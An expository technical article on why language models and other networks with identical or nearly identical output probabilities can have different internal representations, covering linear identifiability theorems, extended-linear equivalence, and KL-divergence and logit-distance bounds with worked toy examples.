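# Models with the same outputs and different internal representations

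## What does it mean for two models to give the same outputs and differ inside?

Two neural networks can produce the same outputs through different intermediate calculations. In a language model, the outputs are probabilities for the next piece of text, and the intermediate results are long lists of numbers called hidden states or representations. Standard training scores only the probabilities, so two models can agree on every probability while their hidden states differ. How far the hidden states can differ, and whether this ever affects behaviour, matters to anyone who compares models, edits them, or tries to infer how a model works from its answers.

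### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a simplified example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) with a four-word vocabulary, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

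Most current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. The update is computed partly from the vectors at earlier positions, through a mechanism called attention. The vector at a position after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. According to *Transformers*, a chapter of the same textbook, the small version of GPT-3 has 12 layers and the largest has 96.

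After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the hidden state, and a matrix called the unembedding turns it into one score per token, called a logit, which can be any number. The model computes each logit by multiplying the entries of that token's row of the unembedding by the matching entries of the hidden state and adding up the products. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the final values are positive and add up to 1.

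Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to make the correct next token more probable. At each position, the loss that training tries to reduce is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. Marconato, Weichwald and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, write out this objective for a model made of two functions, one from texts to final hidden states and one from tokens to unembedding vectors. The objective depends on these functions only through the probabilities they jointly produce, so two models with the same probabilities on the training text have the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't favour one kind of hidden state over another, though the starting weights or the training algorithm may.

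### A coordinate with no effect

A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a hidden state of three numbers. The table shows what happens to two hidden states, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5).

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit for (2, 1, 0) | Logit for (2, 1, 5) | Probability, both states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
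| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Every row has a zero in third place, so the third coordinate doesn't affect the logits. If A is the correct next token, the loss is about 0.41 for both states and would stay the same for any value of the third coordinate. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix turns into all zeros. Here it consists of every vector of the form (0, 0, c), and adding any of them to the hidden state doesn't change the output.

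The softmax adds a little more freedom, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a given state, the probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between unembedding vectors. Suppose the rows were (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The state (2, 1, 5) would then give logits of 7, 6 and 5, and the probabilities would again be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, although the third coordinate now adds 5 to every logit. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, removes this shared shift by subtracting the average logit across the vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues instead subtract one fixed token's unembedding vector from all the others. Subtracting C's row here gives back the rows in the table.

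Real models complicate the example in two ways, the first of which is size. GPT-2's unembedding maps hidden states of only 768 numbers to scores for 50,257 tokens, so it need not have an exact null space. However, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports a few directions in the hidden state that barely change the unembedding's output.

The other complication is normalization. A common version divides the hidden state by its root mean square before the unembedding, so a large third coordinate shrinks the other two. With this step, (2, 1, 0) gives A a probability of 0.60, while (2, 1, 5) gives it only 0.44. The example still holds for the state after normalization, which is what "the last hidden state" means wherever the theory depends on this distinction.

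### Three kinds of freedom

Hidden states can also differ because two models use different coordinates. If we multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by ten and divide the first entry of every unembedding row by ten, the state (2, 1, 0) becomes (20, 1, 0), A's row becomes (0.1, 0, 0), and A's logit is still 2. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) states the general rule that if the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix D.

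Both versions carry the same information, since D converts one into the other, but their geometry differs. Researchers often measure how alike two hidden states are by the cosine of the angle between them. For (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), the cosine is 0.80 before the tenfold stretch and 0.99 after it.

Cain ran the same kind of test on a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. The predictions all stayed the same and the logits moved by at most about 0.000015, but the cosine between pairs of hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each state's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72. Cain reads this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, which seems too high. The overlap is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either list, so 0.72 means that about eight of the ten stayed.

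An arbitrary D works only where the next operation is linear. Many networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which limits the familiar symmetries to changes such as reordering the units or, for some functions, rescaling them. Transformers allow many changes between their blocks. *QuaRot* (2024) describes how to rotate all the hidden states there and adjust the weights to match without changing the output. This works because the usual normalization divides by the length of the vector, and rotation preserves length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as an exception. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated model and its original give the same output for any input sequence, and notes that such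 a change can generally go undetected.

Two models can differ more deeply in a component that the output layer does not use, like the third coordinate in the table, because one model can store information there that the other lacks. One model could always have 0 there, while another has 5 for English texts and −5 for French ones, and their output probabilities would still be identical. Marconato and colleagues show that the parts of the last hidden state outside the subspace that contributes to the logits can be distorted arbitrarily without changing the output distribution.

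This holds for the last hidden state because only the unembedding comes after it. Earlier in the network, the next layer may still use a direction that the unembedding would ignore, or attention may carry it to a later position, where it affects the output. Some popular tools inspect hidden states at every layer by applying the unembedding to them, and *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) points out that they miss these directions.

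Training also leaves open what a model does with inputs that are absent from the training data. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes this for linear networks with one hidden layer. A minimal case has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden unit. The hidden unit computes ax₁ + bx₂, and the output is v times that. If the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the target output 1, fitting it requires va = 1 and puts no condition on b. With a and v both equal to 1, a network with b = 0 and a network with b = 3 both fit the data perfectly, but on the input (0, 1) they return 0 and 3.

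Braun and colleagues distinguish these unobserved input directions from directions that occur in the training inputs but are irrelevant to the targets. A network can represent the irrelevant directions in its hidden layer too, as long as the later weights cancel their effect. Together with the choice of coordinates, this lets the hidden representations vary widely without changing the outputs. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they found a perfect solution in which the hidden states of the items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

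### The same on which inputs?

The networks with b = 0 and b = 3 give the same output on every training input, but they are different functions. People often say that two models "have the same outputs" without specifying whether they mean on every possible input or only on the inputs tested, and the two meanings lead to quite different conclusions.

Marconato and colleagues count two models as having the same outputs when they agree on every finite sequence of tokens. Theorems about what equal outputs imply for hidden states assume equality in this sense. Because there are infinitely many such sequences, testing cannot establish this equality for arbitrary functions. It can be proved for all inputs at once when one model is constructed from the other, as with a rotated transformer. For two models from separate training runs, the evidence is normally that they agreed on a finite list of inputs.

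The three-token example shows how two models can match on every tested input and differ on a new one. Change A's row from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1), and suppose that the third coordinate is 0 for every input in the test. The altered model then matches the original on all of them. But if a new input produces the state (2, 1, 5), the original gives A a probability of 0.67 and the altered model gives it 0.997. The third coordinate is free only in the original, whose output layer does not read it. The test did not reveal this difference because the coordinate was 0 for every tested input.

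Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence of identical outputs. The states (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 0) both make A the most probable token, with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.94, and a test that records only the top answer counts them as the same. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then replaced the values of chosen hidden units with values from another input and checked whether the output followed the replacement. Ten networks needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. This is good evidence that the networks reached the same answers by different mechanisms, but it doesn't show that they gave identical probabilities.

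To get exactly equal outputs, He and colleagues built two networks by hand. One has four noisy units with feedback connections, and the other is a simple chain without feedback. At the delay at which the output responds to the input, both have identical output probabilities for every input, so no number of trials can tell them apart if the experimenter only sets the input and reads the output at that delay. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

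### How a hidden difference could show

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, such as instructions paired with suitable responses. It changes the weights, so A's row might go from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.2). The states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5), which both used to give A a logit of 2, would then give it 2 and 3. A change of coordinates alone can also affect further training. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier work in which rescaling a network's weights kept its function the same but changed the course of its later training.

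Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden state while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises A's logit by 1 in the original example, but by only 0.1 in the version with the stretched first coordinate.

Distribution shift means that a model receives different kinds of inputs from those it was trained or tested on. It can make the networks with b = 0 and b = 3 give different outputs, because they agreed only on the training data. Two models that give the same output on every possible input will still agree after any shift, since a shift only selects different inputs from the same set. Fine-tuning, which alters the model, and steering, which alters its hidden state, can make even those two models give different outputs.

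## If the output probabilities are identical, what must the representations share?

If two models give exactly the same probabilities after every possible text, the parts of their last hidden states that affect the logits must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation. If one model's unembedding vectors span its representation space, that part is the entire hidden state, and two models of the same size can differ only by a linear change of coordinates. If they don't span it, the rest of the hidden state can be almost anything.

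### One formula for many models

Write f(x) for the last hidden state of a text x, which the theory calls its embedding, and g(y) for the unembedding row of a token y. Both are vectors of k numbers. The logit of y is their product f(x)·g(y), and the softmax gives the probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over all tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that this formula covers GPT-2 and GPT-3, BERT (a model that fills in missing words), classifiers with a linear last layer, and some methods that learn from unlabelled images. It also covers models that add a fixed bias to each logit, because one can append a 1 to every embedding and the bias to the matching unembedding.

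The formula allows f and g to be any functions, so the two models may have different numbers of layers or even different architectures, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*.

As before, subtract the unembedding of one reference token y₀ from all the others, so that g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). Dividing the probability of y by the probability of y₀ cancels Z(x), and the logarithm of the ratio is

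log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·g₀(y)

The left side contains only output probabilities and the right side only internal vectors. Two output-equivalent models have the same left side for every text and token, so their right sides must match as well.

### The diversity condition

The span of a set of vectors is every vector you can build by scaling and adding them. A model satisfies the diversity condition if its embeddings and its unembedding differences g₀(y) each span all k dimensions.

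The three-token model from the previous section fails the condition. Its unembedding differences are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and every combination of these has a zero in third place. Different unembeddings wouldn't help, because three tokens give at most two independent differences and the representation has three dimensions. A model with a k-dimensional representation needs at least k + 1 possible outputs to meet the condition. An image classifier with ten classes and a last hidden state of 512 numbers has at most nine independent differences, so at least 503 independent directions in that state have no effect on its output.

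Language models such as GPT-2 usually have far more tokens than dimensions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) conclude that GPT-2 easily satisfies the condition. Roeder and colleagues add that the differences between randomly initialized unembeddings are linearly dependent with probability zero.

These arguments make it likely that a language model meets the condition, but they don't show by how much. An unembedding difference of (0, 0.001) extends the span into the second dimension just as (0, 1) does, but changing the second coordinate of the hidden state by 5 then moves a logit by only 0.005, which few tests would detect. The few directions that GPT-2's unembedding barely turns into logits are roughly like this, so the model can meet the condition and still have directions along which the hidden state can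 change with almost no effect on the output.

### Why the embeddings must match up to a linear transformation

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the probability distribution determines it. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under the diversity condition, the output distribution determines the embeddings up to an invertible linear transformation. This result is known as linear identifiability. Their proof assumed that both models satisfy the condition, but Marconato and colleagues later showed that only one needs to. The proof here follows theirs.

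Let the first model have functions f and g and satisfy the diversity condition. Let the second have functions f′ and g′, the same number of dimensions k and the same output distribution.

1. The log-ratios are equal, so g₀(y)·f(x) = g₀′(y)·f′(x) for every text x and token y.
2. The first model's unembedding differences span all k dimensions, so there are k tokens whose differences are linearly independent. Make these differences the columns of a matrix L, and make the second model's differences for the same tokens the columns of L′. The k equations for these tokens then combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where ᵀ swaps rows and columns.
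3. L is square and its columns are independent, so it has an inverse. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = Af′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The matrix A depends only on unembeddings, so the same A works for every text.
4. The first model's embeddings span all k dimensions too. Choose k texts with linearly independent embeddings, and make them the columns of a matrix E, with the second model's embeddings for the same texts in E′. Then E = AE′. Since E is invertible and all three matrices are square, A must be invertible.
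5. Putting f′(x) = A⁻¹f(x) into the first equation, for the same k texts, gives g₀(y) = (A⁻¹)ᵀg₀′(y). The unembedding differences match up to a linear transformation as well.

Suppose two models give identical probabilities for three tokens, A, B and C. The first model's unembeddings for these tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the second's are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). With C as the reference, step 2 requires the first model's hidden state to be (u, u + v) whenever the second's is (u, v). If the first model's hidden state for some text is (2, 1), the second's must be (2, −1), because any other vector would give different probabilities.

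A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether they encode some concept, such as the language of a text. A linear probe computes a score w·f(x) + t, with weights w and a threshold term t, and checks whether the score is positive. Because w·f(x) equals (Aᵀw)·f′(x), a probe with weights Aᵀw and the same t gives exactly the same scores in the second model. Linear probes can therefore detect the same concepts equally well in either model's last hidden state. Angles and distances can still differ between the models, as the tenfold stretch in the previous section showed.

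Roeder and colleagues also ran a simulation that met the assumptions by construction. They labelled the data with a network that had 18 output classes and a two-dimensional embedding, then trained two more networks of the same architecture on these labels, starting from different random weights. Canonical correlation is 1 when one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other. Between the two trained networks' representations, it rose to its maximum, apart from some estimation noise, after about 4,000 training steps. The test was very easy, since the embedding had only two dimensions and the networks could represent the target exactly. Still, it shows that the linear relation can appear after ordinary training, even when the outputs are not perfectly equal.

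### What remains without the diversity condition

Marconato and colleagues dropped the diversity condition and allowed the two models' representations to have different numbers of dimensions. Let F be the span of a model's embeddings f(x), and G the span of its unembedding differences g₀(y). Any component of f(x) perpendicular to G adds nothing to the product f(x)·g₀(y), and neither does any component of g₀(y) perpendicular to F.

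To remove these idle components, they project each span onto the other. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part that lies in the subspace and drops the perpendicular part. The subspace M is the result of projecting G onto F, and N is the result of projecting F onto G. Writing P for a projection onto the subspace in its subscript, they prove that

f(x)·g₀(y) = (P_M f(x))·(P_N g₀(y))

The overlap of F and G can't replace M and N, because it can leave out directions that affect the dot products. If all embeddings are multiples of (1, 0) and all unembedding differences are multiples of (1, 1), the two lines share only the zero vector, but nonzero vectors from the two lines have a nonzero dot product. Here M is the first line and N is the second.

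M and N always have the same number of dimensions, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the dimension of F minus the dimension of the part of F that is perpendicular to G, so it can't exceed k. It also equals the rank (the number of linearly independent columns) of the table of log-ratios with a row for every text and a column for every token, so the outputs alone determine it.

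Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and if invertible linear maps R and S connect their contributing parts. With primes for the second model, the equations are

P_M f(x) = R P_M′ f′(x) and P_N g₀(y) = S P_N′ g₀′(y)

for all texts and tokens. The maps must also satisfy RᵀS = P_M′ P_N′, which keeps all the products the same. Their Theorem 5 states that two models have the same output distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. When one model satisfies the diversity condition and both have k dimensions, M and N are the whole space and the theorem reduces to linear identifiability.

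The equations don't constrain the embedding components outside M, so these can differ arbitrarily between equivalent models. The theorem also limits how models of different sizes can have the same outputs. If a model with 4,096 dimensions has the same output distribution as one with 768, the larger model's effective complexity is at most 768, so at least 3,328 dimensions of its last hidden state don't affect the output.

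### A concept that only one model encodes

Marconato and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which the embeddings span the first two axes and the unembedding differences span the first and third. Every embedding has the form f(x) = (a, b, 0), and every unembedding difference has the form g₀(y) = (c, 0, d). Their dot product is ac, so a model that stored only a for each text and only c for each token would have the same outputs. M and N are both the first axis, and the effective complexity is 1.

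The value of b can depend on the text in any way. Suppose that half of all texts are fiction, and that a is unrelated to whether a text is fiction or how many words it has. The table shows three models that differ only in b, along with the best accuracy a linear probe for fiction could reach on each. In the third model, b for non-fiction is 1 if the number of words is odd and −1 if even, and both cases are equally common.

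| Model | b for fiction | b for non-fiction | Best linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Third | 0 | 1 or −1 | 75% |

In the first model, a probe separates the two groups perfectly. The second model doesn't encode the distinction, so the probe can only guess. The third model encodes it, but fiction lies between the two non-fiction values, so no single threshold separates the groups. A probe that squares b first would classify every text correctly. All three models give identical probabilities for every text, so nobody could tell from them which of the three results a probe would produce.

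The second model may still answer correctly when a user asks whether a text is fiction. The question becomes part of the input, and the network computes a new embedding from the text and question together, which can favour "yes" or "no". In the first model, the answer is already present in the last hidden state before anyone asks.

The free component doesn't have to be a simple label. In another example from the same paper, the unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of the hidden state then only shifts all the logits equally, so Marconato and colleagues can add a cosine wave to it without changing the output distribution. However, no linear transformation turns one set of embeddings into the other.

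### Patterns that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Researchers have found many linear patterns in language models, and Marconato and colleagues set out to determine which of them the output distribution guarantees. The main one they study, relational linearity, concerns a text s and a question q that follows it. A model represents q linearly if the relevant part of the embedding of s and q together is a linear function of the embedding of s alone, plus a constant:

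P_Γ f(s, q) = P_Γ (B f(s) + v)

The matrix B and the vector v depend on the question but not on the text. Γ is a subspace that contains the unembedding differences between possible answers. For the question "Is the text written in English?", Γ could be the line spanned by the difference between the unembeddings of "yes" and "no". The log-ratio of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the question is then a linear function of f(s), so a linear probe can recover the model's answer from the hidden state before the question.

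By their Theorem 14, if Γ lies within N and the directions of f(s) that determine the answer lie within M, then either all models with the same output distribution have this pattern or none do. The same is true of whether a linear probe can recover the answer. Both requirements hold automatically under the diversity condition.

The fiction example does not meet the second requirement. If the first model's answer to "Is this fiction?" is a linear function of b, the pattern depends on a direction outside M, so the second model can assign the same probabilities to the same answers without having the pattern.

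The guarantee for parallel vectors is weaker and applies only within N. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is known to be roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that two such differences are parallel within N exactly when the log-ratios of the two pairs' probabilities keep a constant proportion across all texts. If the proportion is 1 and "easiest" is ten times as likely as "easy" after some text, then "luckiest" must be ten times as likely as "lucky" after the same text. This condition depends only on the outputs, so all equivalent models share the parallelism within N, and they prove this in Theorem 15.

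The vectors can have any component outside N. In the three-dimensional case, suppose the two differences are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), which are parallel. Replacing them with (1, 0, 3) and (2, 0, −5) changes no output, because the third coordinate of every embedding is 0. The new vectors are about 140 degrees apart, so comparing them directly would show no parallelism.

### Trained models look more regular than the theorem requires

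The theorem allows large distortions outside M and N, which leaves Marconato and colleagues to explain why plots of hidden states and unembeddings often show parallel differences. Researchers often make these plots with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Large distortions would dominate that variation, so the plots would show mostly the distortions. The distortions must therefore be small in the models that people have plotted.

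The paper offers two possible explanations. The models may satisfy the diversity condition, in which case equivalent models of the same size share parallelism in the full space. Or the training algorithm or architecture may favour regular solutions. The first explanation is incomplete because it concerns models with exactly equal outputs and doesn't account for parallelism in separately trained models. What training favours probably matters too.

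The evidence for the puzzle is also somewhat indirect. One of the two plots the paper cites as examples shows word vectors from word2vec, a 2013 model. Roeder and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover word2vec, because it applies an extra nonlinear function to its scores.

### Where the theorems stop

All of these results concern the last hidden state. The proof depends on the logits being a linear function of that state, and they are not a linear function of earlier hidden states. A network could store the cube of a number at one layer, take the cube root at the next, and produce the same output as a network that stored the number itself.

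Roeder and colleagues used about 2,000 sentences to measure canonical correlations between every pair of four GPT-2 sizes. The correlations were much higher in the last layer than in the three earlier layers they tested. That fits the theory, but the theory doesn't strictly predict it, since the models differ in size and give different probabilities.

Real networks may also be unable to implement every function f. Normalization usually fixes the length of the last hidden state, apart from a learned rescaling of each coordinate. If the part that affects the logits is short, the part that doesn't affect them must be long, so a model can't set it to zero. But if this second part has several dimensions, its direction can still vary from text to text, which is enough to encode a concept.

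Training isn't guaranteed to give two models the identical probabilities that the theorems assume. If both models had enough capacity to represent the true distribution of text, and training found the best solution for each, their probabilities would match and Theorem 5 would apply. Marconato and colleagues give reasons to doubt that models can represent that distribution. A fixed number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can represent, and the softmax gives every token some probability, even though some sequences never occur in real text. Their results also require the two models to share a vocabulary, though they suspect that a similar result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies have in common.

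The first three steps of the proof use one text at a time, so they don't require the two models to agree on every text. If the models agree exactly on a list of tested texts, and the first model's unembedding differences span the space, then f(x) = Af′(x) holds for each text on the list, though it can fail for any other text.

The requirement that the probabilities match exactly is harder to drop. As Nielsen and colleagues note, separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, even with the same training data. They had already proved in their 2025 paper that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, while their embeddings are far from linearly related.

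## If the output probabilities are only close, how far apart can the representations be?

If "close" means a small KL divergence, which is what ordinary training reduces, the representations can be so different that no linear transformation approximately maps one to the other. KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens, and the hidden states can differ a lot in ways that affect only those tokens. If the logits are close for every token, including unlikely ones, the representations must be nearly linearly related. But the KL divergence needed to guarantee close logits is so small that separately trained language models are unlikely to reach it.

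### How a small mismatch grows

The proof of linear identifiability matched the two models' log-ratios, log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)], for k chosen tokens. Suppose the log-ratios differ slightly, and let e(x) be the list of differences for those tokens. The same steps then give

f(x) = Af′(x) + (Lᵀ)⁻¹e(x)

The last term measures the departure from the linear relation. Nielsen and colleagues derive a similar equation with rescaled log-ratios in their 2025 paper. The term can be large even when the probabilities barely differ, partly because e(x) contains differences between logarithms. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the other gives it 0.0000001, hardly anyone reading their text would notice the difference, but the log-ratio changes by 4.6.

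The inverse of L can also magnify a small error when an unembedding difference is very short, like (0, 0.001) in the earlier example.

For a single text x, the KL divergence from one model to another is

KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all tokens. Each token's log difference counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose one model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.999, 0.000999 and 0.000001, and the other swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.007, although the models disagree about B and C by a factor of 999. Training has the same blind spot, because a model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's.

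### Rearranging the clusters

The 2025 paper proves a theorem about this weakness. A small version of its construction needs only four tokens and two dimensions. In both models, the hidden state for each text has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of the most probable next token. The models differ in which direction belongs to which token.

| Token | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
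| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

No linear transformation turns the first model's hidden states into the second's, because a linear transformation always sends opposites to opposites. The states that favour A and C are opposites in the first model but at right angles in the second.

Now suppose all the unembeddings have length ρ, and the hidden states stay fixed as ρ changes. For a text that favours A, the first model's logits are ρ for A, 0 for B and D, and −ρ for C. The second model's logits are the same except that B gets −ρ and C gets 0. At ρ = 3, both models give A a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. At ρ = 6, the probability is 0.995 and the divergence is 0.015. At ρ = 12, they are 0.99999 and 0.00007.

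Nielsen and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in two or more dimensions, provided there are more possible outputs than dimensions. As ρ grows, the probabilities of the unlikely tokens shrink exponentially, while the differences between the models' log-probabilities grow only linearly. KL divergence multiplies the probabilities by these differences, so it goes to zero. This doesn't contradict the linear identifiability theorem, which requires identical probabilities, because the KL divergence is above zero at every finite length.

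They measure the mismatch with the mean canonical correlation. Canonical correlation analysis finds the pair of directions, one in each representation, whose coordinates correlate most strongly, then repeats this for the remaining directions. In the four-token example, one pair of directions correlates perfectly and the other not at all, so the mean is 0.5. Nielsen and colleagues ran a two-dimensional simulation with unembeddings spaced evenly around a circle, in which a rearrangement left almost no correlation.

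| Length of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

As a corollary, if every input in a dataset has exactly one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related. Text usually allows several continuations, so a language model's best possible loss isn't zero. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, so most of the vocabulary has negligible probability and little influence on the KL divergence.

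The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but the clusters were arranged by hand, so it doesn't show that training produces anything similar.

### Two image classifiers with the same loss

To see what training does, the same team trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each was a ResNet-18, a standard image model, with its last hidden state narrowed to two numbers. The runs differed only in their random seeds.

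Images of the same class formed clusters, and the order of the clusters varied between runs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between their hidden states was 0.55.

These two networks show that equal performance doesn't require similar representations, but their output distributions are too far apart to illustrate the theorem or to show that trained networks with nearly equal distributions can have dissimilar representations. The KL divergence between them was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other. A value of 1.13 means that, for labels drawn from the first model's predictions, the two models' probabilities typically differ by a factor of about three. The case is also unusual because the hidden state is two-dimensional,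 so ten clusters have to share a plane and few of them can be neighbours.

In all ten runs, automobiles and trucks were neighbours, and so were cats and dogs. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in five runs, frogs came between them in four, and the remaining run had a different order. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating very similar classes would hurt performance, while other classes fit equally well in several places. That agrees with the theory. The network gives "dog" a substantial probability when it sees a blurry cat, so the loss constrains how it places cats and dogs relative to each other. The loss hardly constrains the placement of classes that the network never confuses.

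They also tested whether wider networks are more similar to each other. The networks classified points in a plane by their angle, and each class consisted of two opposite slices of a circle. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar output distributions and representations, and both measures varied less from pair to pair.

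The accuracy filter removed one network with four classes, but with 18 classes only 10 of the 20 networks passed at width 64, compared with 19 at width 256. Part of the trend on the harder tasks may therefore reflect how well the networks had learned them. Because the outputs became more similar along with the representations, we can't tell from this experiment whether greater width would make the representations more similar if the outputs were equally close.

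### Distances that count unlikely tokens

A guarantee requires a measure of closeness that doesn't ignore unlikely tokens. The 2025 paper proposes the log-likelihood variance distance. For each token, we divide its log-probability on every text by the standard deviation of its log-ratio to the reference token. We then subtract the same quantity for the second model and compute the standard deviation of the difference across texts. The distance is essentially the largest such standard deviation over tokens, or over texts when texts and tokens swap roles. In the simulation with rearranged clusters, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost ten-thousandfold.

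If this distance is at most ε, then a measure of representational dissimilarity that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2kε, where k is the number of dimensions. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2k). That threshold is 0.25 in two dimensions, well below the CIFAR-10 pair's distance of about 1.55, and 0.00065 for a hidden state of 768 numbers. The bound is also loose. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to one model's embeddings until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed at or below 0.1, although the bound would have allowed 1.

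In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues analyzed a simpler measure, the logit distance d. Write u(y | x) for the logit of token y after subtracting the average logit for that text. Then

d² = the average over texts of Σ (u(y | x) − u′(y | x))²

with the sum again over all tokens. Every token counts equally. For the two models that swapped the probabilities of B and C, d² is about 95, compared with a KL divergence of 0.007. In the four-token example, d grows from 4.2 to 17 as ρ goes from 3 to 12, while the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.00007.

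They prove that a small logit distance forces the representations to be nearly linearly related:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (kμ)

The first model's logits can vary in k independent directions as the text changes, and μ is their variance along the direction in which they vary least. With k = 2, μ = 4 and d² = 0.8, the mean canonical correlation must be at least 0.9. With μ = 0.1 and the same distance, the bound is −3, which any correlation satisfies. The guarantee is probably weak for models like GPT-2, because some directions in GPT-2's representations barely affect the logits after unembedding, which is likely to make μ small.

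Canonical correlation can be 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings of two models whose distributions differ, so Nielsen and colleagues define a second measure, based on the matrix A from the identifiability proof. When two models have equal outputs, any suitable choice of k tokens and a reference token gives the same A; otherwise, A depends on the choice. The new measure averages the mismatch between f(x) and Af′(x) over all choices, and it is zero exactly when the models are linearly equivalent. The logit distance bounds this measure too, but the bound depends on the worst choice of tokens, so it is weak if any k of the unembedding differences are nearly linearly dependent.

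Another result is that if a linear probe on the first model's hidden state gives the probabilities of some concept exactly, then some linear probe on the second model gives probabilities whose KL divergence from the first probe's is at most a²d²/2. The number a depends on how we build the probe's weights from unembeddings. If the probe compares the logits of "yes" and "no", a is 1 and the bound is d²/2. If the probe uses a direction that the unembeddings barely cover, a is large and the second model may lack a good linear probe for the concept.

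### How small would the KL divergence have to be?

Close logits always imply a small KL divergence, since d² is at least twice the KL divergence. The reverse holds only if no probability is too small. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ on every text, with τ below 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 log²τ / τ) · KL

The probabilities add up to 1, so τ can't exceed 0.00002 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If τ = 0.00001, its logarithm is about −11.5 and the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 53 million. The KL divergence must be below about 0.00000002 for the bound on d² to fall under 1. Whether even that is small enough depends on kμ.

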